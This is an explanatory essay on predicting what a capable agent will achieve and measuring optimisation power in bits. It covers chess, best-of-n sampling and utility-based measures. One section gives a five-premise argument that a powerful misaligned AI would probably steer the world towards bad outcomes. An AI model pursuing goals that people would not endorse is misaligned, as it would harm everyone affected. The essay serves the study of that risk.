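# What a powerful agent's existence tells us about the future, and why good outcomes are a small target

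## Predicting an outcome without predicting the steps

An agent is a system that chooses its actions for the outcomes it expects them to bring about. A commuter driving to work and a chess program are both agents. Someone who knows that a capable agent exists and what its goal is can often predict the outcome with little idea of the steps the agent will take. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have built an account of intelligence on this observation, and also an argument about risk. They argue that if good futures make up only a small part of the possible ones, a powerful AI with the wrong goal will probably steer the world away from them.

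The usual starting point is *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It begins with a puzzle about Garry Kasparov, for many years the world chess champion. A weak player who believes that Kasparov is brilliant still cannot guess his moves. Suppose Kasparov plays a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". To predict either man's next move, the weak player can only look for the best move on the board, and in any given position would pick the same move for both. Believing that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't change the prediction of any single move, which raises the question of whether the belief has any content.

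For Yudkowsky, the belief that Kasparov is the better player is a prediction about how the game will end. Each final position is a win for Kasparov, a draw or a win for Mr. G, with resignation counted as a move into a lost position. The better someone thinks Kasparov is compared with Mr. G, the more probability they put on Kasparov winning. "Kasparov wins" covers more positions than anyone could list, but it is still a prediction, because a draw or a loss would count against it.

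In his other case, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. At each junction the visitor doesn't know whether the friend will turn left, right or go straight on. But even before getting into the car, the visitor is sure they will reach the airport, and would be just as sure if the friend lived in a different district and every turn were different.

Most predictions start from a known state and also cover the steps in between. An astronomer predicts where the planets will be by taking their current positions and running a model forward step by step. Sometimes a shortcut makes this unnecessary. If someone turns a coin over once a minute, a simple rule gives the face it will show after a hundred minutes, but the same rule also gives the face after thirty-seven. The passenger's model predicts the destination but not the turns, and it does not require a starting point.

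The prediction does require the passenger to know that the friend who is driving wants them to catch the flight, and to believe that the friend can plan a route and knows the city. Yudkowsky describes knowing the city as a relation between the friend and the city, and the passenger can believe this relation exists without knowing any street names.

The passenger's prediction depends on the friend's ability to reach the destination and on the passenger knowing what the friend wants. If the friend plans badly, or arrived in town yesterday and has no map, the passenger should be less certain that the drive will end at the airport, since it could end in a suburb instead. If the friend secretly wants the passenger to stay another week, the drive may be just as skilful and its end just as definite, but the passenger will be confidently wrong about where it ends, and more skill on the friend's part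 won't correct that mistake.

### The terms

An *outcome space* is the set of ways things could turn out, as described by the predictor. The passenger might use three outcomes: at the airport in time, at the airport too late, or somewhere else. The friend's insurer would divide the same drive into different outcomes, and both divisions would be valid.

A *preference ordering* ranks those outcomes from worse to better by the agent's own standard. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* requires that any two outcomes be comparable, but allows ties. In its example, programmers want a rocket to bring samples home from another planet, so "samples safely on Earth" ranks at the top and nearly everything else ties for last. According to the essay, an ordering doesn't have to exist in anyone's mind. When probes roll to the bottom of a crater, "lower is better" is only an observer's description of where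 they go.

A *target* is the set of outcomes that a given agent ranks at or above some stated level. For the passenger's friend, the obvious level is arrival in time, though a more relaxed passenger might settle for arriving at all, which makes the target larger. The observer has to set the level before seeing the result, because a target chosen afterwards predicts nothing. *Defining optimization* notes that one can take any course of events and claim that its exact result was what the system was aiming at.

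The *default distribution* gives the probabilities of the outcomes if the agent were absent or did nothing. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes it as our beliefs about the outcome if we do not act or if we take some default action. For the chess game, the default could come from replacing Kasparov with a player who makes random legal moves. The default matters because a forecast is informative only when the target was unlikely by default. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay commented that a person knows nothing if they are 99.9999% sure that the outcome will fall in a class containing 99.9999% of all states.

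Choosing a default takes judgement. For the sample rocket, a forecaster who knows nothing might spread probability evenly over all the space between the two planets. A forecaster who knows how much fuel is on board would spread it over the orbits the fuel could reach, and would find the safe return less surprising. Neither is wrong, but they will disagree about how much the rocket's guidance achieved, so anyone who makes a claim about that has to state the default. With the ordering and a measure over the outcomes, one can express how small a target is as a number, as Yudkowsky does in *Measuring Optimization Power*.

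### Vingean uncertainty

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that no one could write that story. The difficulty is now named after Vinge. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia with much material on AI safety, uses the term for the state of mind of someone reasoning about an agent more intelligent than themselves. They become less confident about the agent's exact actions and more confident about the final result.

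The article's main illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in a match in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted. So when its programmers built a machine that played better than they did, they gave up the ability to foresee its moves. They still knew that it would try to win, and roughly how it searched for ways to do so. Yampolskiy (2019), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system. If the proof holds, it does not rule out forecasting where those actions lead.

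A chess player can be uncertain about each of an opponent's moves and still predict who will win. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a human player assigns a probability to every legal move. If there are twenty and the human has no better idea, assigning 5% to each will at least be well calibrated. RandomBlue chooses its moves at random according to those probabilities. The human therefore has the same expectations about each move from either opponent, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

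A person can predict that Deep Blue will win without predicting its moves because the person cannot calculate what the moves lead to. The rules of chess already determine which moves win from which positions, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power (a "logically omniscient" reasoner) could derive the probability of each result from the probability of each move in each position. A person can't do this, so their belief that Deep Blue's moves will turn out to be good is not contained in their move probabilities.

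The further belief matters when Deep Blue makes a surprising move. Suppose the human expected the move *x* and Deep Blue plays *z*. Let EU[*m*] be the program's estimate of its winning chances after a move *m*. Since Deep Blue plays the move with the highest estimate, the human learns that EU[*z*] > EU[*y*] for every other legal move *y*, including *x*. The move *x* may have been worse than it looked, but *z* also beat all the other moves, so *z* is probably stronger than the human had realised. The human should therefore lower the estimate of their own chances. If RandomBlue plays the same *z*, it has randomly picked a move that the human rated poorly for good reason, and the human's chances improve. An observer who treats an agent's odd-looking actions as blunders is reasoning as if Deep Blue, like RandomBlue, chose its moves at random.

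The effect disappears where a domain is so simple and closed that people already know the best play. No program can play noughts and crosses better than a careful adult. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that only the game on paper can be fully explored, since a player facing a human opponent could also distract or bribe them. The observer does not always need to know the agent's goal in advance. Someone could recognise a well-made alien machine as a product of intelligence with no idea what it was for.

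### Steering and mere regularity

Many things end up in predictable places without any agent. In the comments on *Belief in Intelligence*, one reader gave the example of a pinball machine. Nobody can calculate the ball's path off the bumpers, but everybody knows it will drop into the hole at the bottom, and gravity isn't intelligent. The best reply uses the same contrast as the RandomBlue example. Someone who knows the odds of each bounce can work out that the ball reaches the bottom without any notion of where it is "trying" to go, but someone who knows the odds of each of Kasparov's moves can't work out who wins without also knowing that he is trying to win. Another reader pointed out that the ball would end up elsewhere if somebody raised the hole or fenced it off. Water likewise won't flow uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later.

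A thermostat is a harder case. If it is set to 20°C, one can predict the temperature of the room for weeks ahead, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The commenter who raised this example thought that the driver and the chess champion were also control systems, and that there was nothing mysterious about them. A control system selects its actions to produce a result, so the actions vary with the circumstances, and an observer who knows the result doesn't need to know the actions. This seems right, and it means Yudkowsky's cases are no longer strange, though the predictions still hold. The thermostat differs from the driver mainly in being easier to defeat. An open window in January will stop it from keeping the room at 20°C, whereas a driver who meets a closed road will take another route.

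Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) uses this idea of recovery to define an optimising system. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from any point in a much larger set of starting configurations, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. Flint calls the larger set the "basin of attraction", a term from dynamical systems. A program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate is an optimising system, because it still converges on 1.414 if the estimate is overwritten while it runs. A satellite's orbit is highly predictable, but the definition excludes it because a satellite nudged into a new orbit has no tendency to return to the old one.

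Three cases show where the definition draws its lines.

Flint considers a bottle cap, an example he takes from Daniel Filan. The cap keeps water in a bottle, which is a much narrower arrangement than water anywhere. Flint does not count this as an optimizing system, because the water starts where it ends up, so the target is no smaller than the basin of starting states, and because a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in. Flint does not discuss coins, but a two-headed coin fails for the first of these reasons, since it can never show tails. A weighted coin is less clear-cut. It lands heads from many different throws, even if somebody bats it in mid-air, and to that extent it meets the definition. But if somebody turns it over once it is on the table, it stays turned over. For both coins, "this coin always lands heads" is already the whole prediction, and saying that the coin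 wants to land heads would add nothing.

Flint counts **a ball rolling into a valley** as an optimising system, though a weak one. The ball comes to rest at the bottom wherever on the slopes it starts, even if it is pushed along the way. But this robustness covers only changes to its position and speed, so a barrier across the slope will stop it. If the system also includes a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom, the robot will lift the ball over the barrier. Flint sees no sharp boundary between the two systems, only a scale of increasing robustness. *Defining optimization* calls systems like the ball alone "boring" optimisation. Most definitions include them, although optimisation interests people because its results are surprising.

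Flint imagines a building crew sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If an intruder moves the timber and pulls down some walls overnight, the crew finds the timber and rebuilds the walls. Very many starting arrangements lead to the comparatively few finished houses that match the blueprint, and the system recovers from disturbances that nobody listed in advance. But a disturbance that scrambled the chamber's contents badly enough would leave no crew to rebuild.

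Yudkowsky asks how improbable the final state would have been without the agent, whereas Flint asks whether the system would still get there if something interfered. The bottle cap gives a reason to test for recovery, since an improbable arrangement can persist without anything steering towards it. But Flint's test is too broad, as a critical review of the essay points out. Bacteria spread despite obstacles and a runaway greenhouse effect drives temperatures up, yet neither poses the kind of problem that a mind does. The reviewer's formula is "agency = optimization + learning". An agent can steer towards its goal in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in, as a good driver can in any city after a day with a map. The ball in the valley is therefore an optimising system in Flint's sense but not an agent, because it doesn't choose anything based on what it expects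 to happen.

The robot also differs from the ball in how easily it can be redirected. Altering a few memory cells can change where the robot puts its ball, whereas sending the other ball somewhere else requires reshaping the valley. Flint calls this property retargetability, and gives the example of flipping a sign in the robot's code, which makes the robot work just as competently to put the ball at the highest point it can find. An agent is *misaligned* when its goal favors different outcomes from those that people would endorse, and the robot example shows why this is a separate matter from how competent the agent is.

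### The argument in five premises

The argument for expecting danger from a powerful AI with the wrong goal combines a claim about agents in general with claims about future AI systems and about value.

1. **Ability narrows outcomes relative to a goal.** The more capable an agent is, the more probability an informed observer should put on outcomes that rank high in its preference ordering, and the smaller the target it can reach. This applies to any agent, whatever it is after.

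2. **Advanced AI will have such ability, and such goals, at the scale of the world.** Arbital uses the word "advanced" for systems that could be decisive in events on the largest scale. One property that could make a system advanced in this sense is the ability to reason backwards from a goal through steps that belong to unrelated fields. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither could study the other's work and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. The premise is that AI systems will be able to make connections of that sort across every field that matters, and will use them in pursuit of goals that concern the world at large.

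3. **Good futures are a small part of the possible ones.** A good future here means one above some threshold of value, and the premise is incomplete until somebody names the threshold. It might be human survival, decent lives for most people, or something close to the best that could happen. "Small" likewise needs a measure over the possible futures.

4. **A goal that is slightly off leads outside them.** If a strong optimiser pursues a goal that resembles what people value but leaves something out or gets something wrong, the futures that rank highest by that goal will fall below the threshold.

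5. **Goals are likely to be off.** The people who build an advanced AI will probably not succeed in giving it a goal whose preferred outcomes they would endorse. It will, in other words, probably be misaligned, whether or not anyone intended it.

If all five are true, an advanced AI will probably steer the world to a future below the threshold, and a more capable AI will do so more reliably.

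## Measuring optimisation power in bits

The claim that more capable agents reach smaller targets requires a unit for target size. Yudkowsky proposed the bit in *Measuring Optimization Power*. His method starts from a preference ordering, a default distribution and the outcome the agent reached.

1. Rank the outcomes from worst to best by the agent's own standard.
2. Add up the default probabilities of the outcome reached and of every outcome that ranks level with it or higher.
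3. Take minus the base-two logarithm of that sum.

If *p* is the default distribution, the optimisation power of an outcome *x* is −log₂ Σ *p*(*y*), where the sum runs over every outcome *y* that ranks at least as high as *x*. The sum is the probability that things would have gone at least this well without the agent, so it depends on the choice of default, which people disagree about.

Suppose that eight outcomes are equally likely by default and the agent gets the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the probability of doing at least that well by default is 1/4. Each bit of optimisation power corresponds to a halving of this probability, so the agent scores 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0. If the probability were one in a million, the score would be log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits.

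Yudkowsky takes the logarithm because the results of optimisation are so improbable by default. Someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion shuffles to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Logarithms also let us add the scores for independent targets. An agent that hits a one-in-four target (2 bits) and, independently, a one-in-eight target (3 bits) has hit a one-in-32 target (5 bits).

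In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Alex Altair identifies the score with surprisal, information theory's standard measure of how surprising an event is. The event here is "an outcome at least this good", not the particular outcome. In a draw with a million numbered tickets, every result is a one-in-a-million event. But to someone who doesn't care which number comes up, all results rank equally, so the probabilities of results at least as good as the one drawn sum to 1, and every result scores zero.

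Yudkowsky also connects the score with entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. Suppose a single switch decides whether the world survives, and nobody knows which way it points. Forcing it to the right setting gains one bit. By the second law of thermodynamics, whoever forces the switch must release entropy somewhere, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. Nobody minds what happens to the photon, so the world has become more ordered in the way that matters to people, even though its total entropy has not fallen.

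To judge whether a high score is evidence of an optimiser, an observer has to compare how probable the result is with an optimiser and without one. The score measures only the probability without one. Yudkowsky treats a high score as evidence of an optimiser, and a commenter on his essay correctly objected that this repeats a familiar mistake with p-values. If any optimiser would have managed 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence that there was none, although chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries.

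After any thirty coin tosses, one could suppose a mind that wanted exactly the sequence that came up. Yudkowsky's answer is to count the bits needed to describe what the mind wants and how powerful it is. Supposing such a mind is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of what happens by more than that number of bits.

### Keeping the best of n

The arithmetic is simple for an agent that draws *n* options at random from the default distribution and keeps the one it ranks highest. Engineers do this with language models and call it best-of-*n* sampling. The model writes *n* responses to the same prompt, a second program gives each one a score called a reward, and the user sees the response with the highest reward.

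If there are no ties and each single option is very improbable, the default probability of doing at least as well as one random draw is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Minus the natural logarithm of that probability then follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, as does the lifetime of a light bulb whose chance of failing in the next hour doesn't depend on how long it has burned. The best of *n* draws has the largest value, so it corresponds to the last of *n* bulbs to fail. On average, the first bulb fails after 1/*n* of an average lifetime, the second fails 1/(*n*−1) later, and so on, until the last bulb burns alone for one full average lifetime. The average total is the *n*th harmonic number, H_n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*.

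This gives the average score in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. One bit is ln 2 (about 0.693) nats, so the average score in bits is H_n / ln 2. For *n* = 1,000, this is 7.49 / 0.693, or about 10.8 bits.

The information gain is smaller. It measures how much an observer's probabilities change on learning that an agent is choosing, and is defined as the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the default. Let *u* be the fraction of default outcomes that an option beats. For a random draw, *u* is uniform between 0 and 1, whereas for the best of *n* draws it has density *n u*^(*n*−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which is ln *n* − (*n*−1)/*n* nats. For *n* = 1,000 this is 5.91 nats, or about 8.5 bits.

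| Draws | Average score (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Chance of beating one fresh draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.28 | 67% |
| 10 | 4.23 | 2.02 | 91% |
| 100 | 7.48 | 5.22 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 10.80 | 8.52 | 99.9% |

The last column follows the formula *n*/(*n*+1), which *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) derives together with the divergence. After a hundred draws, the chance of winning can barely rise any further, but the bits keep increasing.

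Several earlier papers treated the divergence formula as exact for language models. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, the model has two possible outputs, each with probability one half, and the agent prefers one of them. The divergence can't exceed one bit, however many draws the agent makes, because making the preferred output certain only doubles its probability. For a thousand draws, the formula gives 8.5 bits. The formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to come up twice. If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2*n*(*n*−1)δ nats, which is about 0.002 for a thousand draws and a δ of one in a billion.

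In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) reached the same bound by turning the rewards into exponential variables. He found that the formula is exact when different outputs always get different rewards and the rewards vary continuously. Merging outputs or rewards can only lower the divergence. A language model's outputs are discrete, so their rewards can't strictly vary continuously, but *BoNBoN Alignment* puts the true value almost at the bound because there are so many possible responses and each is so improbable.

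The first row of the table shows a defect in Yudkowsky's measure. An agent that draws once and keeps what it gets has selected nothing, yet it scores 1.44 bits on average. This happens because the scale puts zero at the worst outcome and every other outcome scores above zero, so the average for a random draw is positive. Even a worse-than-typical outcome, one that chance would match or beat 70% of the time, scores half a bit.

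Subtracting 1.44 from every score would not fix this, because the average for a random outcome depends on how the observer divides up the outcome space. It is 0.5 bits for a coin toss and 1.09 for eight equally likely outcomes. Altair notes the problem in a footnote to *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, where he puts the "default" amount at one bit, the score of the median outcome. He would have expected the average outcome to score zero and the worst to score below zero. He proposes measuring relative optimisation instead, which is the final state's score minus the initial state's score. This is zero if nothing changes and negative if things get worse. The offset hardly matters on a scale of twenty bits, but an observer can learn almost nothing from a raw score of one or two bits.

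Information gain is correctly zero for a single draw, but it doesn't depend on what the agent wants. An agent that kept the worst of a thousand draws would shift the probabilities by 8.5 bits, the same as one that kept the best.

Neither column shows how much better the chosen option is. Mroueh proves a limit on the average gain for rewards whose extreme values are no more common than in a bell curve. If σ is the spread of the reward by default, the average gain is at most σ times the square root of twice the divergence in nats. For the best of a thousand draws, the limit is about 3.4σ, close to the 3.2σ that a bell curve gives. Drawing a million times instead raises the limit only to about 5.1σ. The limit applies to the reward that the agent selects on, and if that reward is only a proxy for what people want, the gain in what they want can be smaller.

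### Preferences that come in degrees

A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. Altair (2012) criticised this in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* by imagining two optimisers that reach equally valuable outcomes. The probability that a better outcome would have happened by default is the same for both, so they get the same score. But if the better outcomes that one of them missed were enormously better, its performance was less impressive.

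Expressing degrees of preference requires a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. The agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher average utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as though it had such a function if its choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions. The numbers are partly arbitrary, because multiplying them all by a positive constant or adding the same amount to each doesn't change the preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

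Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had reviewed the earlier proposals in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, gave a simple example in 2023 where Yudkowsky's measure goes wrong. Three outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely by default. One agent always gets the outcome worth 3. Two of the three outcomes are at least that good, so it scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. Another agent gets the outcome worth 0 or the one worth 4 with equal probability. The first of these scores 0 bits and the second scores log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, so this agent averages 0.79 bits. It scores higher than the first agent, although its expected utility is 2 and the first agent's is 3.

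The average score is even more misleading when the agents are compared with doing nothing. With no agent, the expected utility is 2.33 and the average score is 0.72 bits. The steady agent raises expected utility but scores below 0.72 bits, while the coin-tosser lowers expected utility and scores above it.

One possible reply, roughly the one Altair gives in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, is that Yudkowsky never meant his measure for utilities. For Altair, optimisation only means that a system's state moves up an ordering, as it does when a ball rolls downhill. Degrees of preference aren't needed to describe the ball, but an agent needs them to choose between actions with uncertain results. Suppose five states are ranked from A, the worst, to E, the best. The ordering alone can't settle whether a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D is better than a 40% chance of A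 and a 60% chance of E. On this reply, the measure still works for systems like the ball and for outcomes that an agent has already reached, but it can't be used to rate a risky action before its result is known.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel first tried weighting each outcome's default probability by how far its utility exceeds that of the worst outcome. Getting 4 in the example then scores 0.81 bits. They rejected the idea because adding a dreadful outcome that has no chance of happening changes the score, which it shouldn't. They thought such an addition could make the score arbitrarily low, but in this example, adding an impossible outcome worth −1,000 raises the score for getting 4 to 1.58 bits, the same as under Yudkowsky's measure.

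They then listed seven requirements for a good measure. Its inputs would be the default distribution, the distribution that the agent's action produces, and the utility function.

1. Slight changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
2. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant leaves the score alone.
3. Adding a constant to all the utilities leaves it alone too.
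4. The score is zero if expected utility is the same as by default.
5. Of two actions, the one with the higher expected utility has the higher score.
6. If an agent picks between two actions at random, its score is the average of their scores, weighted by the chance of each.
7. The measure is "interesting and not weird".

The last requirement is informal. An interesting measure would lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utilities directly, and the trouble with impossible outcomes is an example of weirdness. Yudkowsky's measure meets requirements 2, 3 and 6 but fails 1, 4 and 5. It fails the first because a tie changes the sum abruptly. In the example, the best outcome scores 1.58 bits even if the second best is worth 3.999, but if the second best is worth 4, both score 0.58.

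MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's Proposition 1 shows that the first six requirements leave only expected utility, rescaled so that the default has a value of zero. In the proof, requirement 6 makes an action's score an average of numbers attached to the individual outcomes. Requirement 5 means those numbers must rank every gamble exactly as the utilities do. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, two sets of numbers that rank every gamble the same way differ only by a scale factor and a constant. Requirement 4 fixes the constant.

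One remaining measure is the gain in expected utility over the default, divided by the gap in utility between the best and worst outcomes. It gives the steady agent 0.17 and the coin-tosser −0.08, which ranks them correctly. But this is only expected utility in a chosen unit, and it isn't measured in bits. The proposition leaves open whether a subtler scale factor would produce something more interesting. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel consider the proposition moderately strong evidence that none would, and suggest dropping a requirement.

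The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed a measure that drops requirement 6. It is based on disturbance, which is how much an action changes the probabilities, regardless of anyone's preferences, and is measured by a Kullback-Leibler divergence. An action's score is the least disturbance that would have raised expected utility by the same amount. If the action lowers expected utility, the score is minus the least disturbance needed to return it to the default level. Disturbance beyond the minimum does not increase the score.

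In the example, the steady agent changes the world a lot, since it rules out two of the three outcomes. But shifting the probabilities of 0, 3 and 4 from a third each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 would also have raised expected utility to 3. That shift amounts to 0.14 bits, so the steady agent scores 0.14. The coin-tosser scores about −0.02. The scores have the right order and signs, and the measure meets the first five requirements.

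Garrabrant's measure has two drawbacks. It scores whole distributions, so unlike Yudkowsky's measure, it can't score a single outcome. It also uses the divergence of the default distribution from the new one, the reverse of the direction that defines information gain. This divergence is infinite if the new distribution rules out something that was possible by default, so an agent that is certain to get the outcome worth 4 has an infinite score. The divergence in the other direction would give it 1.58 bits.

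### Utility as description length

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, linked utility to bits in another way in 2021. In information theory, an efficient code gives common outcomes short descriptions and rare outcomes long ones. Morse code, for example, uses a single dot for E and four symbols for Q. The best possible code for a given probability distribution uses −log₂ p bits to describe an outcome with probability p. A code built for the wrong distribution still works, but its descriptions are longer on average than necessary.

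Wentworth builds the code around a distribution that reflects what the agent wants. For example, a code could have short descriptions for worlds with a finished house and long ones for worlds with piles of timber. A crew that turns the timber into a house then makes the world shorter to describe. In general, Wentworth gives each outcome a model probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. The description length of an outcome is then a constant minus its utility, so an agent that maximises expected utility also minimises expected description length.

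With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the weights are 1, 8 and 16, which add up to 25, and the three descriptions take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. The steady agent's world always takes 1.64 bits to describe, one bit fewer than the coin-tosser's average of 2.64. This difference equals the steady agent's lead in expected utility.

The expected length is the entropy of the outcome, which measures how unpredictable the agent has left it, plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the actual distribution from the model, which measures how much the two differ. For the steady agent, the entropy is zero and the divergence is 1.64 bits. The coin-tosser has the same divergence, and its extra bit is the entropy of the coin.

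When the agent cannot change the entropy, its choices affect only the divergence, so maximising expected utility means making the world resemble the model as closely as possible. Wentworth adds that one can always redescribe a problem so that the entropy is fixed. For example, if an agent is choosing whether a coin or a die will decide some matter, one can suppose that both the toss and the roll happen anyway, and that the agent chooses only which result counts.

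The result holds as a translation between two ways of describing a goal, but it doesn't provide a measure of optimisation power. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that the number of bits by which one action beats another equals the difference in their expected utilities, and the scale of the utilities is arbitrary. If we write the same preferences as 0, 6 and 8, the steady agent's lead grows from one bit to two, though neither agent has done anything different. Wentworth himself had noted that every utility function corresponds to a whole family of models, one for each choice of scale. Yudkowsky's measure doesn't depend on the scale because it uses only the order of the outcomes.

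### Power, effort, wealth and intelligence

Someone who presses the ground-floor button in a lift gets the one floor they wanted. If the default is a random floor, this scores 3 bits in a building with 8 floors and 6 bits in one with 64, although pressing the button is no harder in the taller building.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* used an extreme version of this as an objection. An agent has two buttons side by side, one that brings about the best possible world by the agent's standard and one that delivers a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more, even though both are equally easy to press. The commenter also pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so any score depends heavily on the environment.

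Part of the answer is that the score depends on a default that nobody has specified. If the default is that someone presses one of the two buttons at random, the perfect world had a probability of one half, and reaching it scores one bit. The huge score comes from a default that spreads probability over all possible worlds and leaves out the fact that somebody installed the button. The commenter anticipated this and held that finding the right default was the whole problem. Earlier in the same discussion, Altair told another reader that the score measures how surprising the result would be to someone who believed that no optimiser was present. On that reading, an easy act can score highly because the score doesn't measure difficulty.

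Optimisation power in bits doesn't measure how difficult a search is, because difficulty depends on the method of search as well as on the target. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* compared a program that climbs a single hill with one that finds the highest peak among many hills. If the two peaks are equally improbable by default, the programs get the same score, although the second search seems the greater feat. Yudkowsky agreed that he was not measuring effort. He thinks effort depends on who is searching, since a problem that baffles one mind can be trivial for another. Another reader later summed up power as what an observer sees of a mind from outside, regardless of how it searches.

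If an agent can only sample at random, the best of *n* draws scores about log₂ *n* + 0.83 bits on average when *n* is large, so each further bit requires doubling the number of draws. A score of 100 bits would take about 7 × 10²⁹ draws, or over 20,000 years at a billion billion draws a second. Humans and chess programs reach very improbable outcomes because they don't search at random.

Wealth raises the score too. The economist Robin Hanson commented that money and political power also let people achieve things that were unlikely beforehand, and asked what set intelligence apart from them. Another reader argued that rich people buy other people's intelligence, as anyone does who buys a telephone instead of designing one. A foolish but rich person who hires good architects can get the house he wants as reliably as a master builder can. Optimisation power is the right thing to measure for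 predicting how events will end, because the source of the ability makes no difference, but it would be a misleading measure of intelligence.

Yudkowsky defined intelligence separately as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" excludes systems such as Deep Blue, which could hit very small targets in chess but none in any other domain. For "efficient", the summary in *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* says that his post of 28 October 2008 divided optimisation power by the resources used, or by the amount of earlier optimisation that went into building the system. The second option matters for machines such as Deep Blue, which had to find good moves afresh in every game, while its programmers had to optimise it only once, however many games it played.

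In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky compared this definition with those of other AI researchers. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment, which covers the cross-domain part. Ray Kurzweil stresses making the best use of limited resources, including time. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum define it as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in what looks to observers like an immense space of possibilities, which is the closest of the three to the idea of a small target.

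Hanson objected to dividing bits by resources. He thought it better to describe a system by a production function, a rule from economics that gives the output for each combination of inputs, and then ask how output responds when one input or feature changes. The best-of-*n* example supports his objection. The agent scores 1.44 bits per draw with one draw and about 0.011 with a thousand. It follows the same procedure in both cases, but if intelligence were bits divided by resources, it would be more than a hundred times less intelligent with a thousand draws than with one.

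## What an agent's existence tells us when its goal is known

Someone sets each of twenty switches by tossing a coin. The chance that all of them end up on is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. An observer then learns that an agent has access to the switches, wants them all on, and succeeds nine times in ten. The observer should now think there is a 90% chance that all the switches will end up on.

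Let *t* be the default probability of the target and *q* the probability that the agent reaches it. Learning about the agent moves the target's probability from *t* to *q*, and the probability of everything else from 1−*t* to 1−*q*. If the observer learns nothing more, the outcomes inside the target keep their probabilities relative to each other, and so do the outcomes outside it. Each outcome inside is then *q*/*t* times as probable as before, and each outcome outside is (1−*q*)/(1−*t*) times as probable. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of these factors, weighted by the new probabilities:

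information gain = *q* log₂(*q*/*t*) + (1−*q*) log₂((1−*q*)/(1−*t*))

For the switches, the first term is 0.9 × 19.85, or 17.86 bits, and the second is 0.1 × −3.32, or −0.33 bits, so the observer gains about 17.5 bits. If the agent never failed, the gain would be 20 bits, the same as the optimisation power of getting every switch on.

The formula gives the least information the observer can gain. An observer who also believes that the agent usually leaves just one switch off when it fails can predict the outcome more precisely, and gains more than 17.5 bits.

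| Default probability of the target | Agent succeeds 50% of the time | 90% | 99% | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0 bits | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 in 2¹⁰ (about a thousand) | 4.0 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 1 in 2²⁰ (about a million) | 9.0 | 17.5 | 19.7 | 20 |
| 1 in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) | 19.0 | 35.5 | 39.5 | 40 |

When the target is small, the gain is very nearly *q* log₂(1/*t*) minus the observer's remaining uncertainty about whether the agent will succeed, which is never more than one bit. Halving the target therefore adds about *q* bits. The gain also rises with reliability whenever *q* is above *t*, at a rate of log₂[*q*(1−*t*)/(*t*(1−*q*))]. For the switches, raising *q* from 90% to 91% adds about 0.23 bits.

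If *q* equals *t*, the agent makes no difference and the gain is zero. As *q* falls below *t*, the gain rises again, because the observer learns that the agent will keep the world out of the target. With a single switch, an agent that leaves it on 10% of the time is exactly as informative as one that leaves it on 90% of the time.

A more capable agent may hit the same target more reliably or a smaller target equally reliably, and the number of bits doesn't show which. An agent that reaches a one-in-a-trillion target 45% of the time gives a gain of 17.0 bits, close to the 17.5 for the switches, but the observer should bet on success only for the switches.

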